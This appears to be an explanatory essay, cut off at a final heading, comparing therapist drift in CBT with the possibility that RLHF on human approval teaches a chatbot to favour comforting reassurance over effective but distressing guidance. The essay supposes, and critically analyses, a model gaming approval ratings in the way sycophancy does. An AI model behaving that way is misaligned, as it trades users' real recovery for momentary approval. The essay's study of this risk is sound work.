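# Can training AI on human approval reproduce therapist drift?

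## What is therapist drift, and why compare it with AI training?

Therapist drift occurs when a psychotherapist fails to deliver a treatment that they have the knowledge and means to deliver. The term comes from work on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that uses set tasks, in and between sessions, to change thoughts and behaviour. Therapists who drift usually leave out the tasks that distress the client or themselves. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are trained partly on human approval of their responses. People may approve of comfort more readily than of a hard but useful task. If so, this training could lead a model to avoid such tasks too.

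Suppose a client has panic disorder, which means she has repeated panic attacks, at least some of them unexpected. Her doctor has checked her heart and found nothing wrong. She and her therapist have agreed that today she will breathe fast and hard for a minute to bring on the pounding heart and dizziness she dreads. But she gets frightened before she starts, and asks whether the therapist is sure and whether this time it could really be a heart attack. The therapist tells her that her heart is fine and suggests they take some slow, calming breaths together. She settles, they postpone the exercise until next week and talk about how her week has been, and she goes home grateful.

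The case is invented, but therapists report something close to it. Deacon, Lickel and colleagues (2013) surveyed therapists about this kind of exercise in *Therapist perceptions and delivery of interoceptive exposure for panic disorder*, and many said they gave a low dose of it together with controlled breathing. *Correlates of Therapist Drift in Psychological Practice*, a review of 66 studies by Speers, Bhullar and colleagues (2022), gives the share who added the breathing as 41%. *Exposure to exposure*, by Kemp, Benito and colleagues (2023), puts it at about 40% and reports that 70% of those therapists, or somewhat more than a quarter of all who used the exercise, wanted to make it less aversive and more acceptable.

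### Why the uncomfortable step matters

The exercise is a form of exposure, in which the client faces what they fear, without escape or reassurance, until they learn they can cope. When the feared thing is a bodily sensation, clinicians call it interoceptive exposure. *Evaluating the effectiveness of a focused CBT training for panic disorder* (Aslam, Jenkin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the cognitive theory of panic, which explains why the exercise makes sense. In this theory, an attack comes from mistaking a harmless sensation for a catastrophe, such as reading a faster heartbeat as the start of a heart attack. People then try to prevent the catastrophe, for instance by keeping still or asking for help. These safety behaviours may lower anxiety now, but they keep the problem going because the person never finds out that nothing would have happened anyway. Kemp and colleagues describe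 the result as a feeling of a "near miss". The client in the example may well conclude that the breathing saved her.

A therapist can be warm without drifting. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively* distinguishes seeking support, where a person wants help bearing distress, from excessive reassurance seeking, where they want to feel more certain of being safe. The paper concerns obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety, but the distinction applies here too. The therapist could have offered support by saying that the exercise is frightening and that they would stay with her while she did it. The breathing is ambiguous. Aslam and colleagues hold that whether an act is a safety behaviour depends on the intention behind it, so taking a few slow breaths to help oneself start the exercise differs from taking the same breaths to prevent a heart attack.

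*Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder* (Pompoli, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) provides the broadest evidence on whether the unpleasant part of the therapy is the part that works. It pooled 72 randomised trials with 4,064 participants to estimate what each component of CBT adds. Interoceptive exposure was associated with better results. Breathing retraining seemed to make people slightly less likely to drop out but did little for recovery. The estimates for single components are mostly very uncertain, so a comparison of whole packages is more useful. The paper compared its most effective package with one that therapists might commonly deliver, which replaced interoceptive exposure with breathing retraining and exposure to feared places. The odds of remission were 2.33 times as high with the most effective package (95% credible interval 1.01 to 5.26).

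In the same analysis, exposure to feared places also added little to remission, even though it is unpleasant too, so discomfort alone is a poor guide to what works. Breathing retraining did no evident harm, but weaker components may use up time that the stronger ones need.

Individual trials point the same way. In *Maximizing the efficacy of interoceptive exposure by optimizing inhibitory learning* (2013), 120 people with a marked fear of anxious sensations had one session each. An intensive version of the exercise reduced that fear more than a mild version did, with or without controlled breathing, so removing the breathing was not enough to make the mild version as effective. *Brief intermittent intense exercise as interoceptive exposure for panic disorder* (Muotri, Luciano and colleagues, 2026) compared 30-second sprints, used to bring on the feared sensations, with relaxation training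 that began with deep breaths. At 24 weeks, average scores on a scale of panic severity had fallen from around 30 to 14.2 in the sprint group and from around 28 to 24.7 in the relaxation group. Those figures cover 72 of the 102 people who entered the trial, and the sprints may have helped partly by making people fitter.

Much of CBT also happens outside the session, as homework. Waller and Turner (2016), in *Therapist drift redux*, describe it as a 168-hour-a-week therapy, with one hour of coaching and 167 hours in which the client applies the lessons. For the client with panic, homework might mean running up the stairs every day without stopping to check her pulse. A therapist who never asks whether she did it has left out most of the treatment, even if the weekly session feels good.

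### Waller's account and the 2016 definition

Glenn Waller, a clinical psychologist who works on eating disorders, named the problem "therapist drift". *Evidence-based treatment and therapist drift* (Waller, 2009) argues that clinicians are poor at carrying out the full range of tasks that CBT requires, especially those that change behaviour. This usually shifts them from "doing therapies" to "talking therapies". Waller attributes the drift to therapists' distorted beliefs, emotional reactions and safety behaviours. In a passage that appears in BPS Research Digest's *Turning talking therapies into doing therapies* (2009), Waller writes that many clinicians are "nice" to avoid the patient's immediate distress and their own anxiety, which leads to "long-term therapeutic immobility".

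Waller presents drift as a common problem, not one limited to bad therapists. In the Norwegian interview *Advarer mot snillisme i terapirommet* (Skjerdingstad, 2023), the psychologist admitted not working by the book and said the same of many colleagues. The interview also describes two forms of drift. A therapist may choose a favourite school of therapy over the one that fits the patient, or keep the right therapy but drop parts of it. The panic case is of the second kind, and so is most of what could plausibly happen to a chatbot, which would keep using the vocabulary of CBT while the demanding parts became rarer.

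The later definition, from Waller and Turner, is the most careful. They describe drift as "failure to deliver treatments that we have been trained to deliver", or to deliver them adequately, even where the resources exist. The failure can be conscious or unconscious. They distinguish drift from poor treatment that results from a lack of training or from a service that does not allow enough sessions. A counsellor who has never heard of interoceptive exposure and offers calming breaths is giving a weaker treatment, but has not drifted.

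Writers on the subject do not always keep to this definition. In a 2023 article, Allen Miller, director of the Beck Institute, a CBT training organisation, keeps to it by treating never having learned CBT properly as a separate problem from learning it and then straying. Speers and colleagues start from much the same definition, but their list of therapist characteristics associated with drift begins with knowledge, based on 20 studies. Some of those studies describe therapists who could not tell which treatments had evidence behind them, which looks more like ignorance than drift.

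The strict version is worth keeping because the remedy depends on whether the therapist already knows what to do. Teaching can fix ignorance, but a therapist who knows what to do and holds back may need something else. Similarly, if a language model cannot write a good exposure plan, its developers need better training data or a more capable model. If it can write one but doesn't, they should look at what they have been rewarding.

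### How developers train a language model

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. They adjust the numbers inside the model (its weights) to improve its predictions. The text includes treatment manuals and many messages telling worried strangers that they will be fine. Developers usually then train the model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text.

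At this point the model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Suppose the client with panic disorder writes to a chatbot. Her heart is racing, it feels like all the other attacks, and she wants to hear once more that she is safe. If the chatbot answered her message 100 times, 60 responses might reassure her and suggest slow breathing. The other 40 would acknowledge how bad it feels, point out that asking again is part of the pattern she is working on, and encourage her to do the exercise she and her therapist agreed on.

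The next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It goes roughly like this:

- People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. Developers collect a great many of these comparisons.
- Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people will prefer and gives any response a score.
- The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the policy from moving too far from the base policy, the model as it was before this stage.

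If the people making the comparisons tend to pick the soothing response, the reward model will score it higher, and the 60 in the example might become 90. This can happen without anyone wanting it, since the developers may have asked for helpful responses and the raters may have believed they were choosing them.

Many chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Developers can train a reward model on the clicks, or adjust the policy directly so that responses like those with a thumbs-up become more probable. The user then judges the response, often seconds after reading it. Unlike a paid rater, the user in the example is having a panic attack and has just asked for relief.

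The main reason for the comparison with therapists is when the judgement is made. According to BPS Research Digest, Waller thinks clinicians often avoid challenging a client because they fear a negative judgement, and that they need to know nobody is judging them by a passing rise in the client's anxiety. A model trained on ratings of single responses is judged the way those clinicians fear, by how each response strikes someone at that moment rather than by whether the client can take the stairs alone in three months.

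### What would count as drift in a model

A resemblance in tone between a kind therapist and a kind chatbot would prove very little. For a change in a model to be the same phenomenon, four conditions should hold:

1. The model can produce the effective behaviour.
2. It produces that behaviour less often after the training than before.
3. The behaviour that replaces it is more comfortable for the user.
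4. The reward caused the change.

Capability is on the list because Waller and Turner insist on skill. One way to check it is to ask the trained model to write the reply a good CBT therapist would give to the Tuesday-night message. If the model writes the more demanding reply when given that instruction, but the soothing one when given only the message, it has the skill. Resources matter too. A chatbot that knows nothing of the user's medical history and may never hear from them again is like a therapist whose service allows too few sessions, so it would be unfair to count its declining to run an exposure exercise as drift. A better test would be something it could responsibly do in one message, such as explaining why more reassurance is unlikely to help for long.

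To show the required fall in frequency, researchers must compare the same model before and after the training. Someone who looks only at a finished chatbot and finds that it comforts too much cannot tell whether training on approval caused this, because the chatbot may have picked up the habit from reassurance in its pretraining text.

The definition has to include comfort because useful behaviour can disappear for other reasons. For example, a model might stop encouraging exposure and start answering every mention of a racing heart with advice to call an ambulance. The user would probably be more frightened than before, and the more likely cause would be a developer's caution about medical risk. To show that rewarding approval causes the decline, researchers would ideally train copies of one model on the same prompts with different rewards, then check whether the useful behaviour declines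 only in the copies rewarded for approval.

Anxiety is central to Waller's explanation of why therapists drift, but it is not one of the four conditions. They concern what a model does and what in its training caused that behavior, so a model could meet all four without any inner state that resembles anxiety.

Therapist drift overlaps somewhat with sycophancy, which means affirming a user's view or wishes at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. But the therapist in the example said nothing false, because the client's heart really was fine. A check for factual errors would miss the fault in that reply, whether it came from a therapist or a chatbot. Finding the fault requires knowing what the treatment called for at that moment.

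People who work with AI also use "drift" for two different things. One is a change within a single long conversation, as when a chatbot grows more agreeable over two hundred messages but returns to its old behaviour in a new conversation. The other is a loss of accuracy after release because the world has changed, as when a health service revises its guidelines and the model keeps giving the old advice. The model's weights stay the same in both cases. Drift like the therapist's would be a change in the weights, made during training. It would show in the first reply of a new conversation, and on questions whose best answer has not changed for years.

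## Why do trained therapists drift, and does it harm clients?

Becker-Haimes, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Maladaptive Anxious Avoidance in the Context of Implementation of Evidence-Based Interventions*, recall a clinician who had attended a 12-hour workshop on exposure for anxiety disorders. The clinician now thought exposure was a great treatment and could see how it would work, but said, in the authors' paraphrase, "I'm never going to do it, I just don't think I can", because it would be too stressful.

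Researchers have proposed several reasons why a therapist like this holds back. Most of the evidence concerns exposure therapy, and most of it comes from surveys in which therapists report their own feelings and practice. These surveys can show correlation but not causation. The main exception is an experiment on therapists' beliefs.

### The therapist's own anxiety

In 2012 Waller, Stringer and Meyer surveyed clinicians who treat eating disorders. Waller and Turner report that the more anxious clinicians were less likely to ask patients to keep diaries, eat in a structured way or carry out behavioural experiments, in which a patient tests a feared prediction in practice. According to Speers and colleagues, no therapist in that survey used any CBT technique more than half the time.

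In *The interaction of therapist experiential avoidance and extraneous clinical information*, Rabin measured experiential avoidance, the tendency to steer away from one's own unpleasant thoughts and feelings. The 164 participants planned treatment for a written case of OCD, and those who scored higher on experiential avoidance gave exposure less time. The correlation was −0.30, so the trait accounted for about 9% of the variation in planned time.

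Churm (2023), in *Assessing the Link between Individual Differences in Distress Tolerance*, found a similar pattern among CBT therapists in the UK. Most chose exposure for a written OCD case, but they also planned to use therapist safety behaviours, such as reassuring the client that they are safe, teaching them to relax during the exposure, and stopping it early. Therapists who struggled more with their own distress planned less exposure and more of these behaviours.

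Therapists may be anxious partly because they can't know how a session will go. The therapist in the panic example can't be sure what the minute of fast breathing will be like, or whether the client will come back next week. Turner, Tatham and colleagues reported in 2014 that clinicians who tolerate uncertainty poorly have more concerns about delivering various parts of CBT. Waller and Turner predict that such clinicians will be the quickest to learn never to suggest change, but the survey didn't test this.

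Drift could also cause the anxiety. A therapist who rarely does exposure gets little practice, and unpractised people are often nervous. In interviews for *Clinicians' Experiences of Delivering Cognitive Behaviour Therapy Ten (CBT‐T)* (Hewitt, Coker and colleagues, 2025), 13 clinicians who deliver a ten-session CBT for eating disorders described becoming less anxious and more confident as they treated more people. Two training studies cited by Becker-Haimes and colleagues provide better evidence that anxiety is a cause, because courses that targeted therapists' anxiety led to better delivery than ordinary courses did.

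### Beliefs about exposure and about fragile clients

Some therapists avoid exposure because they think it is dangerous, cruel or unethical. In *Assessing therapist reservations about exposure therapy*, Deacon, Farrell and colleagues (2013) built a questionnaire to measure these beliefs. Therapists' scores were very stable over six months (the two sets of scores correlated at 0.89), and those with more negative beliefs planned more cautious treatment for a hypothetical client with OCD. This is another correlation, and on its own it doesn't show that the beliefs cause the caution. A therapist who dislikes doing exposure might come to believe bad things about it to justify avoiding it.

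In *Do negative beliefs about exposure therapy cause its suboptimal delivery?* (2013), Farrell, Deacon and colleagues avoided this problem by shaping participants' beliefs about exposure. They trained 53 people in the basics of the treatment, then gave some of them extra information that made it seem safe, tolerable and ethical, and gave the others information that made it seem the opposite. Each participant then ran an exposure session with a confederate who played the client.

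The participants with negative beliefs drew up a less ambitious hierarchy (a list of feared situations in order of difficulty), picked a less frightening task, and tried to keep the client's anxiety down during it. Those with positive beliefs were more likely to push the client, for instance by encouraging them to do the opposite of what their fear prompted. Churm adds that only four participants guessed what the experiment was about, so they were unlikely to be just doing what they thought was expected.

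Because Farrell and colleagues changed the beliefs and then saw delivery change, this is causal evidence, and it fits the strict definition of drift fairly well, since everyone had just learned how to do the task. But there are some limits to what it shows:

- Waller and Turner describe the participants as clinicians, but the experiment had to start by teaching them the basics, so they may not behave like therapists with years of practice.
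- The experiment changed beliefs and not anxiety. Someone who has just heard that a treatment is harmful has a sensible reason to go gently, even if they feel perfectly calm.
- A confederate cannot recover or get worse, so the experiment shows nothing directly about harm.
- According to Churm, both groups let the client use safety behaviours. Negative beliefs made delivery more cautious, but something else must explain why the group with positive beliefs did this too.

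In 1973 the psychologist Paul Meehl described a related belief among some clinicians, the "spun-glass theory of the mind", in which the patient is so fragile that asking for any change might break them. Waller and Turner point out that these patients may be in extreme distress for the rest of the week anyway. The client with panic disorder, for example, already has a pounding heart and dizziness several times a week without a therapist beside her.

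According to Churm's account of *Why do clinicians exclude anxious clients from exposure therapy?* (Meyer, Farrell and colleagues, 2014), therapists who would exclude more kinds of client also held more negative beliefs about exposure and had higher anxiety sensitivity, or fear of their own anxious sensations. This suggests that when therapists judge a client unready for exposure, they are sometimes responding to their own beliefs and fears rather than the client's condition. Consistent with this, participants in Rabin's study gave exposure less time when the written case contained irrelevant clinical details, as though any complication were a reason to hold back.

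Therapists often say they soften the task for the client's sake. Meyer, Kelly and Deacon (2020) conclude in *Therapist beliefs about exposure therapy implementation* that training should address the belief that therapist safety behaviours are necessary, especially to protect the client. The research that Churm reviews gives that belief little support. Exposure is low-risk, people with a second disorder generally still benefit, and a recent meta-analysis found that fewer people drop out of exposure treatment for OCD than out of other treatments.

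### Fear of damaging the relationship

Therapists also worry about the therapeutic alliance, the working bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. Waller and Turner think therapists overrate its importance to recovery, which weakens the case for skipping a difficult exercise to protect it. They cite two meta-analyses in which the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.22 and 0.26, which means the alliance accounts for roughly 5% to 7% of the variation in outcomes. They also cite several studies that followed clients over time and found that early improvement in symptoms led to a stronger alliance. One clinician whom Hewitt and colleagues interviewed likewise said that the alliance grows when patients manage to make the changes.

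Waller and Turner describe a 2014 survey by Brown, Mountford and Waller in which more anxious therapists using CBT for anorexia reported that their patients gained less weight. The suggested explanation is that anxious therapists believe more strongly that the early alliance with the patient decides the outcome, so they put less effort into changing how the patient eats. But the therapists supplied the figures themselves, and having patients who gain little weight could well make a therapist anxious.

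Waller and Turner go further and suggest that a therapist who avoids pushing a patient is protecting their own sense of being a positive figure in that person's life. On this view, the therapist fears losing the patient's approval, which is different from a working relationship that can survive some firmness. The therapist may also be misjudging what patients want. Fear of losing approval is the proposed cause that looks most like training AI on human ratings, but it rests mainly on clinical interpretation. The surveys measured how much therapists value the alliance, and a therapist can value it without needing to be liked.

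### The accommodation cycle

Waller and Turner combine these causes in a cycle of accommodation, in which the therapist's way of coping with anxiety feeds the client's. Becker-Haimes and colleagues describe much the same cycle in more detail. Applied to the client with panic disorder, it would go like this:

1. The exercise is due. The client gets frightened and asks whether this time it could be a heart attack.
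2. Her fear makes the therapist anxious, and the therapist doubts being able to handle what might happen next.
3. The therapist suggests slow breathing and postpones the exercise.
4. The client calms down, and so does the therapist.
5. The next time she is frightened, the therapist suggests the breathing sooner, and she is quicker to ask for reassurance.

Relief leads to more softening through negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. The client learns that asking for reassurance ends her fear, while the therapist learns that giving it ends the discomfort of watching her afraid.

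Like the client, the therapist does not find out that the client could have got through the minute of fast breathing. So a therapist who believes that exposure is too much for this client will go on believing it, however many sessions they have together. Eventually the therapist may stop planning exposure at all, and the avoidance is then hard to notice because there is no distress left to escape from.

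Relaxation, by contrast, usually calms the client straight away, and Becker-Haimes and colleagues think therapists find this rewarding. They cite studies in which clinicians who had learned CBT took up relaxation quickly and kept using it. Exposure is one of the hardest techniques to sustain. The cycle predicts this difference, although relaxation is also easier to learn and takes less preparation.

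Researchers have observed the softening itself. Churm describes a 2020 study in which Benito and colleagues reviewed videos of exposure sessions and found therapist safety behaviours in 40% of exposure tasks and with 80% of patients. The evidence linking a therapist's anxiety to softening is mostly self-report. The claim that the therapist's relief leads to more softening in later sessions is an inference. Becker-Haimes and colleagues propose the cycle as a conceptual model based on research on anxious patients, where there is strong evidence that avoidance maintains anxiety.

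To observe the whole cycle, researchers would need to track a therapist's distress during sessions and test whether a bigger drop after softening makes the therapist more likely to soften next time. Without this, habit or lack of time could also explain the softening. In a survey of 230 clinicians who work with young people, which Churm also cites, 56% named session length as a barrier to exposure. However, when Harned and colleagues trained clinicians in exposure, organisational factors did not predict who went on to use it.

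The part of the clinical account most like a user's thumbs-up is the relief a therapist feels within seconds of a response, and it has the least direct evidence. This leaves a gap in the comparison with AI. But even if relief matters little for therapists, a model could still drift in this way, because developers adjust its weights according to ratings.

### How common is drift?

Therapists can drift even under close supervision. In *Therapist Drift from CBT is Associated with Substance Use Among IPV Offenders*, McElroy, Pezzino and colleagues (2026) studied men with a substance use disorder whom courts had sent for treatment after violence against a partner. A trial assigned 62 of them to 12 weekly sessions of either drug counselling or a CBT programme that addressed substance use and violence together. The therapists were experienced addiction counsellors who had two days of training in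 the treatment they delivered and an hour of supervision a week.

McElroy and colleagues classed drift as high for 25 of the 62 men, or 40.3%. The share was similar in the two treatments, at 11 of 29 men in CBT and 14 of 33 in drug counselling. (The paper calls the 40.3% a share of sessions, but the counts are of clients.) The scores came from a 28-item questionnaire that the therapists filled in about their own sessions. Therapists tend to judge their own work generously, so actual drift may have been greater. The paper also gives no cut-off between high and low drift, and a different one would have changed the percentage. The questionnaire covers all kinds of departures from the manual, so a high score does not mean that a therapist was going easy on the client.

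Estimates from ordinary practice depend just as much on what researchers count. Tschuschke (2014) rated sessions from eight kinds of psychotherapy and found that only 4.2% to 27.8% of what therapists did was specific to the therapy they were meant to give. About 18% to 27% came from other approaches. The rest was common to most therapies. Much of that is unlikely to be drift, because a therapist who follows a CBT manual perfectly still spends a lot of time listening and asking questions.

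### Does drift make treatment less effective?

The best evidence of harm concerns particular ingredients of therapy, as in Pompoli and colleagues' comparison of panic treatments with and without interoceptive exposure. Benito and colleagues' recordings provide similar evidence. According to Churm, patients did worse when their therapists did more to reduce fear during exposure, and better when their therapists encouraged them or made the task more intense. The recordings can't show whether the calming or the struggling came first, since therapists may be more inclined to calm patients who are already struggling.

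Speers and colleagues cite two studies with larger contrasts. In an outpatient clinic, 43% of patients who received CBT for panic disorder showed clinically significant improvement, compared with 19% of those who received the clinic's usual treatment. In a university training clinic, patients who received evidence-based treatments improved more than other patients and needed fewer sessions (about 10 on average, compared with 20). These studies show what a client may lose if the therapist abandons an effective treatment altogether, but most drift is a smaller departure.

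The results on harm in McElroy and colleagues' trial are hard to interpret. Within the CBT group, men whose therapists drifted more were more likely to use alcohol or cocaine (t(15) = −3.40, p = .004). The effect was large for alcohol alone (standardised difference 0.85). But the paper also reports a difference close to zero (−0.08) for alcohol and cocaine combined, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. Drift was not significantly related to substance use in the drug counselling group, or to violence. Substance use could also cause drift, because a therapist whose client has just relapsed has a good reason to drop the planned topic.

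Sceptics say that if drift did much damage, it would show up in research on fidelity, which covers how closely a therapist follows a treatment (adherence) and how skilfully they deliver it (competence). Trained raters usually score both from recordings of sessions. *Therapist drift* (2016), a Good Medicine blog post about Waller and Turner's review, calls drift a "red herring", arguing that clients of more adherent and more competent therapists don't do clearly better.

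The post relies mainly on *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, Derubeis and Barber, 2010), which pooled 36 studies and found almost no relationship between therapists' adherence or competence and treatment outcome. Several teams have since done similar analyses, including Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues (2014), who looked only at CBT. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) looked at children and adolescents, and *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) looked at adults. The table gives the correlations with outcome.

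| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Adherence | Competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Webb and colleagues | 36 studies of adults | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues | 7 studies of CBT | not significant | 0.24 |
| Collyer and colleagues | 29 samples of children and adolescents | 0.096 | not significant |
| Power and colleagues | 62 studies of adults | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.17 |

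These correlations are small, and even one of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the differences in outcome. When Power and colleagues looked only at studies that allowed for some therapists getting better results than others across all their clients, the correlation for competence fell to 0.03. Waller and Turner treat a correlation of 0.22 to 0.26 as a reason not to make too much of the alliance, and the same reasoning applies more strongly to adherence.

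Power and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link with outcome for what they call integrity, which combines adherence, competence and avoiding methods from other therapies. The correlation was 0.15 across four samples, and 0.23 across three samples from studies that allowed for differences between therapists. But these are few samples, and the studies did not all define integrity in the same way.

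Defenders of fidelity can reply that most of these studies took place in clinical trials or training clinics, where therapists get close supervision and all deliver the treatment in much the same way. If adherence hardly varies, it can't explain much of the variation in outcomes. Power and colleagues make this point and suggest that the relationship may be stronger in routine care. A standard formula shows how much difference it could make:

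r in trials = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation in ordinary clinics, and u is the spread of adherence in trials divided by the spread in ordinary clinics. If r is 0.20 and adherence varies half as much in trials as in ordinary clinics, the correlation in trials will be about 0.10.

This is a fair point, but studies of routine care have not so far found the stronger relationship between fidelity and outcome. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* covers 29 therapists and 85 patients at two clinics in Stockholm, and neither adherence nor competence predicted how patients did. Tschuschke also studied routine care and found no relationship between fidelity and outcome. However, with only 85 patients, the Stockholm study had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 and only about a 15% chance of detecting one of 0.1.

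A better reply, when the concern is drift, is that a total adherence score can miss the part of treatment that matters. Suppose the therapist in the panic example sets an agenda, reviews the client's diary, explains the cognitive model and assigns homework, but replaces the exercise with slow breathing. A rater might score this session highly on most items, and the average would hide the one omission that is important according to the theory. Benito and colleagues rated specific acts during exposure and did find a relationship with outcome.

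The averages also hide differences between disorders and therapists. Power and colleagues found the strongest link between competence and outcome in treatments for anxiety disorders, where exposure is used most, but a negative link in treatments for addiction. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes* summarizes a study by Branson and colleagues in which competence had no consistent relationship with outcome, yet the most competent 10% of therapists had the best results and the least competent 10% the worst. Ordinary variation in skill may not affect outcomes much, even if very poor delivery does.

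Good Medicine's post also argues that if drift were common, therapists would get worse over the years, and that psychotherapists don't seem to. Waller and Turner cite a 1982 review that suggests they do get worse. Neither finding would settle how common drift is, because a therapist who softens exposure from the first year onward would show no decline.

The evidence doesn't establish Waller and Turner's claim that drift is an important reason why therapy underperforms in routine practice. There is much better support for the narrower claim that clients with panic disorder benefit less when therapists leave out interoceptive exposure. A fair test of a language model would therefore give more weight to whether it still offers specific steps known to work than to how closely its replies resemble a CBT manual overall.

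### When departing from the protocol is right

Many therapists would say they leave the protocol because the client needs something else. The clinicians in Hewitt and colleagues' interviews knew they were departing from the manual. They added sessions, brought in material from other therapies and worked on problems besides the eating disorder. One said the protocol leaves no room to slow down or adapt, but that "with a real person" they often have to.

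If good therapists adjust how closely they follow the manual as a case develops, then neither constant adherence nor constant departure would predict a good outcome. Owen and Hilsenroth tested this idea in *Treatment Adherence* with 70 clients in psychodynamic therapy, a treatment that explores feelings and relationships. They expected clients to do better when their therapist's adherence varied over the course of treatment. Such adjustments could also hide a real benefit of adherence. If therapists follow the manual most closely with the clients who are hardest to treat, adherence will correlate with poor outcomes even if it helps every one of those clients.

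Waller and Turner accept that therapists need judgement to apply a protocol flexibly. But they cite reviews in which clinicians' unaided judgement did worse than rule-based methods, and more experienced clinicians did no better. They also note that therapists usually attribute their departures from protocol to the patient's severity, resistance or lack of motivation, and rarely to anything about themselves. Hewitt and colleagues' interviews contain hints of both kinds of reason. Some clinicians said that ten sessions were too few for complex cases, which may be true. They also found it painful to end treatment with someone who had not made enough changes, and extra sessions would spare them from having to do so.

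Becker-Haimes and colleagues consider a therapist's avoidance a problem when it mainly serves the therapist's feelings instead of the client's interests. If a client has just lost a close relative, however, the therapist's discomfort about starting a demanding exercise is probably a good guide, and changing the plan is right. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a single session, because a therapist who softens the task out of kindness may say exactly the same words as one who does it out of fear.

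Comparing many sessions should make it easier to tell drift from responsiveness to clients. A responsive therapist will sometimes make the task harder than planned, for instance because a client is coping better than expected, and will soften it more for a bereaved client than for a nervous one. If nearly every departure from the plan makes the session more comfortable, whoever the client is, drift is the more likely explanation.

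## Do people prefer the comforting response to the useful one?

A therapist who swaps the panic exercise for slow breathing often assumes that the client would prefer the breathing. If clients do prefer it, a model trained on their ratings will learn to offer breathing. If they prefer the exercise, the same training should make the model more likely to stick with the exercise. So the comparison with AI only works where the responses people approve of differ from the ones that help them.

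### Alliance and recovery

Therapy researchers usually measure approval through the alliance, which clients and therapists rate on questionnaires. *Psychotherapy Works* reports a current correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome, slightly above the early figures that Waller and Turner cite. This correlation comes from 295 studies and more than 30,000 courses of therapy, and means that alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. In CBT for OCD, where exposure is central, *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports a correlation of only about 0.16, based on a handful of studies.

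Clients who rate the alliance highly therefore tend to do a little better, which seems to count against the idea that relying on approval makes treatment worse. But these correlations come mostly from comparing different clients, while RLHF compares two responses to the same person. Clients who get on well with their therapists could do better on average even if every one of them would gain more from the exercise than from the breathing.

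Alliance also covers more than liking, so a client who dreads an exercise but agrees that it is the right thing to do can still give a high score. Waller and Turner warn therapists not to mistake a consistently good relationship for a good working alliance, which needs firmness as well as empathy. A thumbs-up button doesn't distinguish a good relationship from a good working alliance.

Early improvement may strengthen the alliance, as Waller and Turner argue, but newer evidence suggests that the alliance also influences symptoms. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* summarises a meta-analysis of individual patients' data that found alliance and symptoms were reciprocally related within the same patient over the first seven sessions.

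Single studies disagree about the direction:

- In *The Relationship Between Working Alliance and Symptom Improvement in Cognitive Therapy*, alliance after the first session predicted how severe patients' post-traumatic stress was at the end, even after allowing for how severe it was at the start. One session leaves little time to improve, so improvement probably did not produce those ratings.
- *Effects of therapeutic alliance on patients with major depressive disorder* lists three studies in which improvement predicted alliance, though in one of them the result was only a trend.
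- *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence* followed 98 people through CBT for depression and found no significant link between alliance and earlier improvement. The correlations were 0.14 and 0.20, too imprecise to rule a link out.
- Fernandes (2022), in *Therapeutic Alliance in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy in Child and Adolescent Mental Health*, reviews a study of anxious children in which improvement predicted the alliance ratings of fathers and therapists but not those of mothers or the children themselves.

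If the alliance grows stronger partly because the client improves, a therapist who gets the client through the exercise may be better liked a month later than one who keeps postponing it.

### How clients react to exposure

In *When Attempts to Help Backfire*, Dunning, Khan and colleagues (2025) review research on anxious children and adolescents and find little support for the fear that exposure damages the alliance or drives clients away. Kendall and colleagues compared CBT for young people with a treatment based on support and education. When the CBT therapists introduced exposure, the alliance kept improving as much as it did in the other treatment.

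One later trial compared exposure-based CBT with traditional CBT, and another compared it with relaxation. Neither found a difference in drop-out. In the relaxation trial, 57.3% of the exposure group responded to treatment, compared with 19.2% of the relaxation group. So the young people were about as willing to stay in either treatment, although exposure helped about three times as many of them. The similar drop-out is reassuring for therapists, but it also means that attendance didn't show which treatment was better. A chatbot developer who judged responses by whether users came back could have the same problem.

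Exposure may still reduce approval of the therapist. In a study of young people with OCD that Fernandes reviews, alliance ratings continued to predict outcome despite the exposure work, but parents' ratings of the alliance fell significantly later in treatment. Researchers also know little about what happens when the relationship does suffer. *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, a meta-analysis by Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), found only four publications that directly measured ruptures (strains or breakdowns in the relationship) and related them to outcome.

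Waller and Turner cite two studies by Becker and colleagues, from 2004 and 2009, in which patients seemed more positive about exposure therapy than their therapists were. They also cite a study in which patients choosing a primary care doctor were more likely to put technical skill ahead of interpersonal skill. They suggest that therapists who assume patients want less of the evidence-based techniques may be engaging in "erroneous mind-reading".

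But people's opinions of a treatment can differ from their reactions in the middle of it. People in exposure trials have agreed to take part, and someone choosing a doctor on paper is not frightened. The client in the panic example had also agreed to the exercise, but she still wanted reassurance when the time came. Her therapist may be right that she wants reassurance in the next five minutes, even if the therapist is wrong about what she wants from treatment.

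Comfort can also help. Supportive therapy relies on empathic listening and a strong relationship, and according to Dunning and colleagues, it leads to good outcomes for about half of young people with anxiety disorders. It is less effective than CBT, but many of those clients would have good reason to rate it highly.

### How people rate AI advice that takes their side

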